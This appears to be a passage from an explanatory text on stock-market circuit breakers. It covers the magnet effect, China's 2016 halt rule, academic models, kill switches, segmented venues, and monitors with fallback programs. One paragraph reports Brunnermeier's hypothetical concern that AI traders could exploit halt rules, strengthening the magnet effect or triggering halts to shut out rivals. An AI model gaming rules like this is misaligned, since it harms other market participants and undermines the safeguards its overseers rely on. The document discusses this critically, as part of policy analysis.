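A *circuit breaker* stops trading across a whole market after a large fall. US exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the 1987 crash. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The market-wide halt operated only once between 1988 and the start of 2020, then four times in ten days in March 2020 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

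A halt gives people time to think, as the five-second pause did in 2010, but it also gives them a reason to sell before it starts. Suppose selling now costs a trader 1% and getting stuck until tomorrow would cost 3%. The trader sells if the probability of a halt is above ⅓. Each sale brings the market closer to the halt, which gives the next trader more reason to sell. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in theory that selling early like this can make price movements worse.

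China introduced a stock market circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large shares moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if the index moved by 7%. The market reached both limits on the first day. On 7 January, it reached the 7% limit one minute after reopening from the first halt, according to DW's *China shares trade suspended*. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

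*Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, notes that the same rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer alone. The exchanges had tested the design on prices from 2015, when traders had no such halt to anticipate. In the earlier notation, they had data on E(M₀) but needed E(M₁).

It is less clear how much the breaker contributed to the fall. Investors were already nervous because a ban on sales by major shareholders was about to expire. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quoted a spokesman for the regulator, who said that the breaker wasn't the main cause but had done more harm than good. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility, though they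 had only two days of halts to study.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, compared a model market with and without a breaker. Investors in the model don't want to hold shares they may be unable to sell, so as a halt approaches, the price has to fall further to attract buyers. In the model, the breaker made prices more volatile near the limit and a halt more likely. In E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, the researchers found that volatility, trading volume and the likelihood of large falls all rose as the market approached a limit. This fits the model, but markets are often more volatile after a fall anyway, so the pattern alone doesn't show how much the breaker contributed.

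According to Chen and colleagues, a circuit breaker does more good if it mainly stops irrational speculation, and more harm if it mainly stops people from sharing risk. Its effect also depends heavily on where the limit is set. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) present a model in which a well-chosen limit reduces early selling, but one that is too tight can encourage it by capping how far the price falls while people rush to sell. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests basing halts on volatility instead of price, which weakens the magnet effect in its model.

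Halting trading in one share may also protect others. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that a halt might not improve later trading in the suspended share, but that in a falling market it helped to stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares.

### Kill switches and segmented markets

Brunnermeier accepts that halts have helped to contain flash crashes, but argues that AI traders could treat a halt rule as one more specification to exploit. They could strengthen the magnet effect, trigger a halt to shut out rivals, or take positions that profit when trading restarts. There is no direct evidence of this yet, but traders do prepare for halts. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* reports that in March 2020, a substantial minority of traders seemed to have automated rules for handling market-wide halts,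 although there hadn't been one for more than twenty years.

A *kill switch*, which shuts down AI trading altogether, could do more damage. Firms would lose their hedges midway through a trade, lenders would demand more collateral, and much of the market's liquidity would disappear, because algorithms supply most of it. If the economy came to depend on AI traders, people might not dare to use the switch. Requiring a person to approve large trades is also a weak safeguard, because someone who can't understand a trade can only approve it blindly.

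Brunnermeier mainly proposes dividing the market into one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the fast venue failed, people could still trade in the slow one, and regulators could temporarily let essential business move across. This arrangement would make a kill switch more credible and keep human traders in practice, whereas an unused backup tends to decay. When the Iberian power cut of April 2025 stopped card payments, people could pay in cash only because it was still in use.

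Brunnermeier concedes that the proposal has drawbacks. A single market gives traders more liquidity and more ways to share risk, so a divided one would be less efficient in normal times. The separation might also be hard to maintain. Traders in the slow venue could follow an AI's advice, and anyone allowed to trade in both venues could carry a price fall from one to the other, much as traders passed the selling in E-minis on to individual shares in 2010. Brunnermeier doesn't estimate the size of the benefits or drawbacks.

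### Monitors and fallbacks

A single component can have a backup too: when a monitor detects that the assumption A has failed, a fallback program F takes over from the verified program M. The designer has to prove three things about the combination:

1. The monitor reports the failure while F can still succeed.
2. F's own assumption holds in the conditions that made A fail.
3. The result is acceptable even if a neighbour causes the switch on purpose.

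To meet the first condition, the designer has to give an assumption such as "a buyer eventually appears" a deadline, such as one minute.

The third condition is easy to overlook. Adding a fallback gives neighbours a new way to influence the component, and an attacker made $30,000 from one such fallback, the forced-sale rule.

Pausing gave that attacker no profit, but it could benefit a competing seller. Suppose another fund also has ten lots to sell, one a minute, and each lot sold by either fund lowers the price by 0.2%. If both sell at the same time, the price falls by 0.4% a minute, and the other fund recovers about 97.8% of its holding's starting value. If it instead makes the verified program pause by selling two lots quickly at the start, it recovers 98.9%. On a $1,000,000 holding, the difference is about $11,000.

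The seller can do better by arranging a buyer in advance. Suppose a dealer agrees to buy any unsold lots at 98% of p₀. The program offers each lot at no less than 0.998 times the previous price, and if a lot hasn't sold within a minute, the dealer buys all the remaining lots. Each lot sold in the market brings in at least 98.02% of p₀, and each lot the dealer buys brings in 98%. Other traders can still force a sale to the dealer, but before the dealer's fee, G holds whatever they do.

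The proof now depends on the dealer. In a crash like that of 1987, the dealer might have to pay 98% of the starting value for shares worth 78% of it, and would lose $200,000 on a $1,000,000 holding. A refusal to pay would be obvious, so a deposit would only have to exceed what the dealer would save by refusing. A deposit of $80,000 gives the dealer a reason to pay as long as the shares are worth more than 90% of their starting value. This is a much weaker assumption than that the price falls by at most 0.2% per lot. But if the same deposit covers ten such sellers who all need the dealer at once, the dealer gains by refusing as soon as the shares are worth less than 97.2%.
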